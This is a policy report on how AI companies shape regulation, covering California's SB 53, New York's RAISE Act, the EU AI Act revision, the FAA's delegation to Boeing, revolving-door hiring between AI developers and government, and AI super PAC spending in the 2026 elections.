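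When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Supporting the bill therefore demanded little of Anthropic, but the existing practices also made the rule realistic. The law now prevents these developers from dropping the practices when competition gets tougher.

A year after legislators took mandatory audits out of SB 53, the largest developers promised voluntary audits in the White House accord. They may have changed their minds about the value of outside checks, or they may have objected all along only to audits whose terms they did not control.

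### How New York's bill changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its own bill on frontier models, in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly criticised it that month. He thought its key definitions were too broad, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and the possibility of multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations was a real risk for smaller companies. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it did not apply to small companies.

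Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with the legislature. According to press reports, her first proposal replaced most of the bill with California's text, nearly word for word. She signed the bill in December 2025 after the two sides agreed on a compromise.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
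| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer may not release them | No ban |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | None | An office in the state's financial regulator |

The outcome matches Clark's complaints only in part. Fines fell by 90%, and California's definitions replaced many of the bill's own, but the 72-hour deadline stayed. The most important provision removed, the ban on releasing dangerous models, was not among Clark's main complaints. Other companies and investors also lobbied against the bill, and Hochul had her own reason to prefer California's text, since companies can comply more easily with laws that are similar.

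Legislators gave up a great deal, but the changes are easy to see because a complete earlier version exists. Without it, New Yorkers would know that their state had an AI safety law but would have no reason to suspect that an earlier version would have banned the release of dangerous models.

### The EU's code and the revision of its AI Act

The EU had thirteen independent experts from outside the industry draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI between late 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants commented on three public drafts. Companies still had an advantage. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the leading developers got dedicated workshops with the drafters, while most civil society groups had far less access.

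Google and Meta publicly criticized the drafts in February 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the requirements unworkable. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the sections on copyright and outside testing went beyond the AI Act.

Google got more of what it wanted on copyright than on testing. The March draft would have required developers to look into the copyright status of training material they obtained from others. The final code dropped this duty, which angered publishers and artists. But it kept the requirement for outside testing of the most capable models. A developer may skip the tests if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These exceptions could be broad, depending on how the European Commission interprets them.

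The experts tried to meet some of the companies' objections, but Meta refused to sign, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the code is voluntary, a company can decline to sign if the drafters overrule it.

The AI Act itself came up for revision soon afterwards. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. The pause would cover both high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models. Within about a week, Mistral also said it would sign the code of practice, a way to comply with some of the duties it had asked the EU to delay.

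That November, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The general-purpose duties, which had begun to apply in August 2025, stayed in force. The companies thus got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, but not the postponement of the general-purpose duties, which would have helped frontier developers most. Besides lobbying, the delay also happened because the committees writing the technical standards were badly behind schedule and companies did not yet know what compliance would involve.

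The Parliament and the member states also changed the Commission's text in ways companies had not asked for. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register a system in a public database if they judged it not to be high-risk. The negotiators restored that duty, which lets outsiders see when a company has exempted itself. They also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The proposal had drawn on meetings attended mostly by companies, but legislators with their own staff and legal authority could still rewrite it.

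### When the company also certifies the result

A government can go further and let a company decide whether its own product meets the rules. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

The FAA has good reasons for this. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that bringing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than anyone in government, and US airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the 737 MAX entered service.

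Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who needed to understand the change did not.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A 2020 report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee described how this delegation affected what the FAA was told. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing's own engineers considered potentially catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew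 about this, and none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

In 2021, under an agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The deception would have mattered less if the FAA had kept enough of the work to notice the change on its own.

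Boeing also helped to write the rules on delegation. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the company had pushed for provisions in a 2018 aviation law that made it harder for the FAA to take work back from manufacturers. Trump signed the law weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, too late for it to have affected the plane's certification. In 2020 Congress reversed course, requiring the FAA to approve each authorised employee and making it illegal to interfere with their work.

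Nobody has given an AI developer this much authority. The accord's auditors cannot approve a model on the government's behalf, and there is no federal licence for them to grant. AI regulators may still be more tempted to delegate than the FAA was, because they have fewer experts and the products change faster. The FAA at least began with its own engineers and detailed safety requirements, and it could ground the aircraft, which it did three days after the second crash. An AI office that delegated its testing from the first day might never learn enough to tell when a company's certificate was wrong.

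### What would make company drafting acceptable

Companies should be allowed to suggest text, because a developer's engineers may be the only people who can tell whether a definition of "safety incident" would cover ten events a year or ten thousand, and because a precise proposal is easier to criticise than a vague complaint. The danger depends on what happens to the text after the company sends it.

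People first need to know who wrote the text. Nobody has time to examine every clause equally closely, and knowing the author helps people decide where to look, even though a clause is good or bad regardless of who wrote it. If officials and critics know that a definition came from Meta, they can ask how it would apply to Meta and what Meta left out. The public learned of Zuckerberg's role in the accord only after the signing, and only from anonymous sources, whereas Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was public while legislators could still act on it.

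A competing draft also helps, as New York's two versions show, because comparing drafts reveals what each leaves out. But the competing draft's author must want something different from what the company wants, like the second expert in Krishna and Morgan's model. A safety group or a university could write one, but it would need lawyers and more time than the week the accord took. A government that wants competing drafts may have to pay for some of them.

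Above all, someone in government must be able to rewrite the company's text, which takes time and expertise as well as legal power. Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied on model bills most when they had the least capacity to improve them. The FAA had full legal power over Boeing but had delegated so much of the work that it missed a change to the aircraft. The EU is the best example here because its legislators rejected parts of a proposal that companies had welcomed.

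A voluntary pledge is the hardest text for officials to rewrite, because every change needs the companies' consent. A government can gain leverage by threatening to legislate, but on the day of the signing Trump ruled out restrictions. Clayton's task force, which has until mid-February 2027 to finish its work, could define what counts as an independent auditor and ask that the auditor's findings go to the government as well as the companies' boards. The six companies could still refuse unless Congress made those terms law.

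## People who move between AI companies and government

Officials who can rewrite a company's draft need to understand frontier AI, and often the best place to learn about it is at one of the companies. Developers, in turn, hire people who know how governments make decisions. This movement between government posts and the companies those posts oversee is usually called the revolving door. It can influence policy in at least four ways, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about the others.

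### Four mechanisms and what they predict

Former officials may sell clients access to their old colleagues in government. Officials still in government may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, even if nobody has mentioned a job. People who have spent years in the same circles may come to share an outlook and see the industry's assumptions as common sense. People who change jobs also bring their skills with them, which can make a regulator better at testing models or a company better at obeying the law.

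Motives are hard to observe, but the mechanisms predict different behaviour.

| Mechanism | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Selling access | A former official earns less once the old contacts leave office |
| Favours in hope of a job | Officials are lenient before they leave, mainly towards likely employers, and more so when those employers are hiring |
| Shared outlook | Officials lean towards the industry even when they have no job in prospect |
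| Transfer of skill | Former officials keep their value when their contacts leave, and officials who want a private job work harder to show what they can do |

### What clients pay former officials for

Lobbyists who used to work in government tend to say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure. This is hard to check because a talented Senate aide probably has both good contacts and a good grasp of the subject. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the effects of contacts and knowledge by looking at what happened to lobbyists who had been congressional staff when the politician they had worked for left Congress. The departure costs the lobbyist a contact but doesn't change what they know about subjects such as tax or defence.

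Lobbyists who had worked for a senator immediately lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. In *The Power of K Street*, an article on an earlier version of the study, the same economists put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist and found that it lasted at least three years. The loss was larger when the departing politician was more senior. Revenue would have fallen gradually if the lobbyists' careers had been fading along with their former bosses', so the sudden drop is good evidence that clients were paying for the connection. The revenue that remained may reflect skill or other contacts. The study measures only what clients bought, and they may have paid for access that changed no law.

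*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tested the same question on about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008, almost the whole industry. It counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. This measure is rough, since it picked up only about 40% of the known pairs of politicians and former aides.

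When legislators moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to take up the new subjects too. The overlap in new subjects was between 17% and 77% higher than average for connected pairs of lobbyists and legislators, depending on the statistical controls. This suggests that lobbyists are not mainly experts, because an expert in health care would keep working on health care whoever sat on the health committee.

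They also found that expertise mattered. Among non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician, 17% came from the other party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians therefore seem more willing to cross party lines for an expert, as Krishna and Morgan's model of two advisers would predict. Lobbying firms also charged 3% to 5% more for work involving a relevant specialist, and 8% to 10% more for work involving someone with a relevant connection. The largest premium was for people who had worked in the White House.

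### What officials do before they leave

The studies of lobbyists cover the period after people change jobs. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann used US patent office records to look for favours done before the move. Patent examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications. The data covered over a million applications and more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom had left for law firms, according to *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, an article by Boult, one such firm.

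Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who admires one firm's work might innocently approve more of its applications and later join it. To test this explanation, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the fact that people choose a city as well as an employer. They report in a summary for the Cato Institute that examiners were also lenient towards other firms near the one that hired them, which were plausible employers too. The effect was weaker during recessions, when firms hire fewer people. The extra patents also made broader claims and drew fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners had lowered the standard.

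A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms (The New York Times, *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*). Those who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive, the opposite of what would be expected if they had been courting those firms with leniency (Treasury & Risk, *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem*, 2012). They were more likely to refer cases for criminal prosecution or to name a chief executive as a defendant. The study also found some signs of favour-seeking.

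The difference probably comes from the work. Patent examiners make thousands of decisions that few people notice, and their future employers want approvals. SEC trial lawyers work in public view, often against the kind of law firm that may later hire them. Those firms defend companies against the SEC, so they want people who know how to build a case, and they lose nothing when tough enforcement scares more companies into hiring lawyers.

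The SEC study also covers only cases that the agency brought, so it would miss a lawyer who was aggressive in court but had quietly let another investigation drop. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* argues that the subtler effects of the revolving door may not show up in this kind of data, and *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

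Shared outlook is even harder to measure, but hiring patterns offer some evidence of it. Investors can sue companies for fraud themselves, and their lawyers do much the same work as the SEC's enforcement staff. A lawyer writing for ProMarket found that none of the enforcement division's senior or middle managers in January 2020 had ever worked on the investors' side, and that none of the 2015 staff the writer identified had left to work there. The SEC could therefore know the defence lawyers' view of a case better than the investors' view, even if nobody had traded a favour.

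Government testers of AI models are like the trial lawyers when they get a model to carry out a cyberattack, because the developer can reproduce the result and it shows potential employers the tester's skill. But a decision to leave out a test or describe a worrying result mildly is more like a patent examiner's approval, because few outsiders could question it. Patent examiners were also most lenient when firms were hiring quickly, as frontier developers are now.

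### From government to the AI companies

Several US officials joined OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. The table draws on *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026). The entry for Paul Christiano comes from The Financial News (2026), and those for Chris Liddell, Sihao Huang and Thomas Lind come from *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

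| Person | Earlier public role | New role | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board | February |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser who helped shape early AI policy | Head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team | June |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court justice, then co-leader of the state's expert group on frontier AI | Anthropic's chief global affairs officer | August |
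| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the US testing institute | Director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | September |
| Sihao Huang | Leader of the AI team in the White House science office | Head of frontier compute strategy at Anthropic | September |
| Thomas Lind | Head of policy for the national cyber director | OpenAI's national security policy team | By October |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization | November |

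Other former officials took roles at AI companies earlier. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's testing institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Birhane and colleagues cite a French example, Cédric O, a former digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI developer Mistral.

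The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against such moves, counted 98 senior Biden administration officials who went to AI companies, among which it includes Amazon and Meta. The count rose above 100 in August. It shows that the companies are recruiting from both parties, but it doesn't show who was hired for their contacts and who was hired to run a security team. The group also accepts that some career officials would have stayed in government if the Trump administration had not pushed them out.

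Developers have several reasons to want former officials. The companies know how many ways the administration can affect their business, from government purchases to export controls, according to Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in a report carried by Eastmoney. For example, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September. Nie Duncan also said that officials who want to shape AI governance often have more influence inside a developer than in government.

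Skill is the easiest explanation for some hires. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes developers recruiting intelligence staff to protect their models from foreign spies, and counterintelligence experience is useful for that work regardless of who runs the CIA. Political ties look more relevant to OpenAI's state policy team, though its recent hires may also be very good at the job. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that they include a former aide to the speaker of Georgia's House and Jessica Schumer, a daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer.

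### From the companies into government

Britain's AI testing institute hired early from the developers, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, both for senior technical posts. Michael Kratsios was US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then worked at the data company Scale AI, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office.

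In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its plan to appoint Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of the US testing institute. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. If the dispute was the reason, the decision had more to do with politics than with the institute's independence.

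Investors have held more influential posts than researchers have. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, led White House AI policy until early 2026, together with Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks then moved to the president's council of science advisers, and Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

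The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him waivers from the conflict-of-interest rules, saying these interests were too small to affect his work. Sacks's spokesperson denied any conflict and said that he had followed the rules. A person who owns hundreds of such stakes gains from light regulation. They may support it sincerely, as someone with no AI investments could, but the public has no way to check.

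### Reading these moves fairly

No public evidence shows that any of these people traded a decision for a job. Ball left the White House in August 2025, about ten months before announcing the move to OpenAI, and has often criticised both the AI industry and the government. Cuéllar's expert group recommended the kind of outside checks that legislators later cut from SB 53, so its advice does not look like an attempt to win a developer's favour.

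Lind's move fits the access mechanism best because Lind's former boss, Sean Cairncross, is still the national cyber director and helps run the working group on the White House accord. By the reasoning of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, a former head of policy is most valuable to OpenAI while Cairncross holds that post. Lind also knows a great deal about cybersecurity, which OpenAI would want in any case. Whether Lind's job changes when Cairncross leaves could show whether access or expertise mattered more.

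Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving the Pentagon. As Army secretary, he had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a policy that could help OpenAI and hundreds of other suppliers. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship with the government. But Driscoll reportedly left after clashing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so he is unlikely to improve the company's access to the Pentagon's leaders.

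Christiano's move into government raises a concern about shared outlook more than about access. Before joining the government, he worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit from which METR later grew. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk often know one another and move between developers, nonprofits and testing institutes. They may be right about the danger, and many of them want stricter rules than the companies do. But an institute staffed by them could still neglect harms they think about less, such as the effect of AI on low-paid workers.

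### Why governments hire from companies anyway

Governments have a strong reason to accept these risks, because much of what a tester needs to know is never published. This includes how training runs go wrong, which safeguards engineers privately distrust, and what a developer could measure if someone insisted. People who have worked for a developer know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is evasive. Without them, an agency has to rely on the company's account, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. Excluding them to protect the government's independence could therefore make it rely more on the companies.

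LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a think-tank report on national security crises, finds that the vast majority of US experts on AI security work outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and federal hiring and security clearance are too slow to bring them in during an emergency. But LawAI also lists universities, research centres such as RAND, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research as sources of essential expertise. Its evidence shows that the government must hire from outside, but only partly supports the need to hire from the companies it oversees. The case for hiring company staff is strongest for testing unreleased models, because developers have experience with this that almost nobody else can get.

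The restrictions that governments usually put on such hires each deal with only some of the mechanisms.

A cooling-off period stops former officials from contacting their old agency for a year or two, which works against selling access. Some evidence supports this timing. When the SEC questions a company's filing, the company may have to amend it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023) describes a study in which companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of issuing an amendment. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the result, which suggests that contacts lose their value with time. The government also loses little expertise under a rule against contact, since a former tester can still take a technical job at a developer.

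Former officials who are barred from contacting their old agency can still advise colleagues who do. POGO notes that a former SEC enforcement chief could not appear before the agency for a year but could help from behind the scenes. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studies former congressional officials who join lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists, and rules based on registration would miss them. A ban on contact after the move also doesn't stop officials from doing favours for a future employer before it. A ban on working for any developer would address those favours, but it would make public service a large sacrifice for an AI researcher, who has only a handful of possible employers at the frontier.

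Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect a past, present or likely future employer. This works well in an agency that oversees thousands of companies. CAISI deals with only a few, so an evaluator from Anthropic who avoids Anthropic's models would spend much of the time judging Anthropic's competitors. Recusal helps even less with rules that affect the whole industry. Sacks could not have stayed out of every decision that affected AI companies and still done the job.

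Owning shares creates a conflict of interest that is easier to remove. Suppose a new government tester still owns $2 million of stock in the AI company they left. A rule that lowers the company's value by 5% would cost the tester $100,000, perhaps most of a year's public salary. Selling the shares ends the conflict, though the sale may take a long time if the company is still private.

Higher public pay weakens officials' temptation to please a future employer, and it may persuade good people to stay. Britain's institute has advertised senior technical posts at up to £145,000, more than half of it an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. A leading developer can still offer several times that. The institute has recruited strong researchers anyway, which suggests that a government can compete for people who want to do this work if it narrows the pay gap. But higher pay doesn't obviously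 stop officials from sharing the developers' outlook. An agency would do better to address that by hiring some of its experts from universities and civil society groups with no ties to the developers.

The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of high-level posts, especially those that deal with AI policy or government purchasing. The government would lose far less expertise this way than if it banned all company staff, because engineers who test models for dangerous capabilities need experience that few people outside the developers have. An official who negotiates over preemption also needs to understand the technology, but can learn much of what they need from those engineers.

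## Campaign money, access and pressure on critics

Besides hiring a lawmaker's former aides, a company can spend money on the lawmaker's next election. US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, though a committee funded by a company's employees may give each candidate up to $10,000 over a primary and general election. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, companies and rich individuals have also been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs.

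This money might influence policy by helping to elect people who already agree with the donor, or by getting the donor meetings with whoever wins. It might also frighten other lawmakers, who see a colleague attacked and decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Frightening them costs the least per lawmaker because one campaign can influence many. If 50 legislators were each considering an AI safety bill, spending $8 million against every one of them would cost $400 million, but a single $8 million campaign could be enough if the other 49 believed they might be next.

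### What donations buy

In the early 1970s the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there is so little money in politics if money buys policy. The defence industry gave candidates and parties about $13 million in the 2000 elections, and the US government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts that year. If donations had reliably secured contracts, companies should have kept outbidding each other until donations were far larger.

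*Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that people donate mainly to take part in politics, giving more as they get richer, and that most donations are not purchases. Only one in four of the earlier studies it reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy votes. Such studies can also mislead, because farm groups, for example, give to senators from farming states, who would probably vote for farm subsidies anyway. After adjusting for differences between legislators and between their constituents, the researchers found little relationship between contributions and votes.

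Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, looked for the benefits in share prices. They compared companies whose favoured candidate had narrowly won with companies whose candidate had narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and if having a favoured candidate in office helps a company, the winning group should become more valuable. The paper found no detectable gain on average. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* similarly found that major rulings on campaign finance had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies involved, even though the rulings affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving.

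GBH (2014), however, describes a study of Congress's two tax-writing committees in which companies that donated had lower and steadier tax rates in the long run. But companies that care most about tax probably also hire the best tax lawyers, so the donations may not explain the difference.

These findings are good reason to doubt that an AI company can simply buy a law, but they mostly concern ordinary contributions. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* points out that a donation would have to buy access, the access would have to change a politician's behaviour, and that behaviour would have to become policy, all of which is unlikely for $10,000. An $8 million campaign is 800 times as large, and Fowler and colleagues had limited data from after *Citizens United*.

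Their method would also miss some effects that matter for AI. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear would do so regardless of who wins a close race elsewhere. Preemption would help every frontier developer, including those that gave nothing, so the donors' share prices might not rise any more than their rivals'.

The evidence that donors get meetings is more direct. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment with CREDO, a liberal advocacy group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members lived in the district and had donated to campaigns, but CREDO told only a random selection of the offices about the donations. According to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog, offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time when they thought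 the visitors were just constituents, and 12.5% of the time when they knew the visitors were donors.

Those percentages come from only about a dozen meetings with senior people, so the true size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show why donors did better. In remarks quoted by ThinkProgress, the researchers said offices might hope to raise money from donors, or might expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote.

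Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no advantage for donors who sent public-records requests to city governments in five states. But the law requires officials to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress choose whom to meet. The visitors in CREDO's experiment were ordinary donors, and someone who has given $25 million to a super PAC would presumably get better access than they did.

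### Two networks and Meta's committees

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and rewarding friends in both parties.

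Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light AI regulation and a single national standard. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The super PAC has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

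Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and reportedly another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, said it had raised $30 million from other groups before Anthropic's first gift (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

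Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's donation on elections. This restriction achieves less than it seems to, because a group that can pay for research and public education with Anthropic's money has more of its other donations left for campaigns.

Meta set up its own committees to focus on state politics, where most AI laws have come from. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races, starting in Texas and Illinois. By August, super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate were spending on state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). In federal races, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

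### The campaign against Alex Bores

More of that money went into the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan than into any other race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had opposed the original bill, and it made Bores its main target even though it accepted the weaker version that became law.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Some of its advertisements contained little about AI and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities. Bores says he quit over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of the group's donors.

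Bores's supporters spent much more. Public First spent about $15 million, by Sataua's figures. A Politico tally cited by City & State (2026) comes to about $18 million because it includes a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total at $19 million. Rival candidates called Bores a pawn in a corporate fight, and the Associated Press paraphrased Leading the Future as saying that he was the only candidate who was "bought and paid for".

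Bores had the larger sum behind him but lost the June primary to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted. The attacks may have cost Bores those four points, but Lasher had other advantages. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) lists the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Kathy Hochul, as well as $10 million in spending by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win.

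The attacks made Bores, a previously little-known state legislator, nationally famous, and they may have helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin is on Bores's side of the argument, and candidates often gain support as voters learn who they are.

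Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Before the vote, Carson had said, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

The campaign may have been aimed more at other politicians than at Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First wanted to show that it would help such people. Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other legislators.

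It is very hard to tell whether they did, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. The evidence we can see suggests they did not. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race after openly criticising AI super PACs. But we can learn little from his case about colleagues who decided to keep quiet.

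### What the money achieved in November

In late October, Leading the Future had $34 million but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and attributed this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs.

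The table shows what happened in some of the closer races the two networks entered. The figures come from Sataua and from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that favours data centres | Graham lost |
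| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary from Public First | Marques lost |
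| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, responded to the AI money with the insult "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The results give the industry little to boast about, but they don't prove that this kind of spending fails. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most of the losers in the table were Republicans, who might have lost regardless of AI money. The sums were also small for a Senate race.

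Spending on safe seats can't have changed who won them, so it makes more sense as a way to get meetings with legislators, who will know who helped them even if they were always going to win. It also raises a super PAC's success rate. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92% in 2026. According to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

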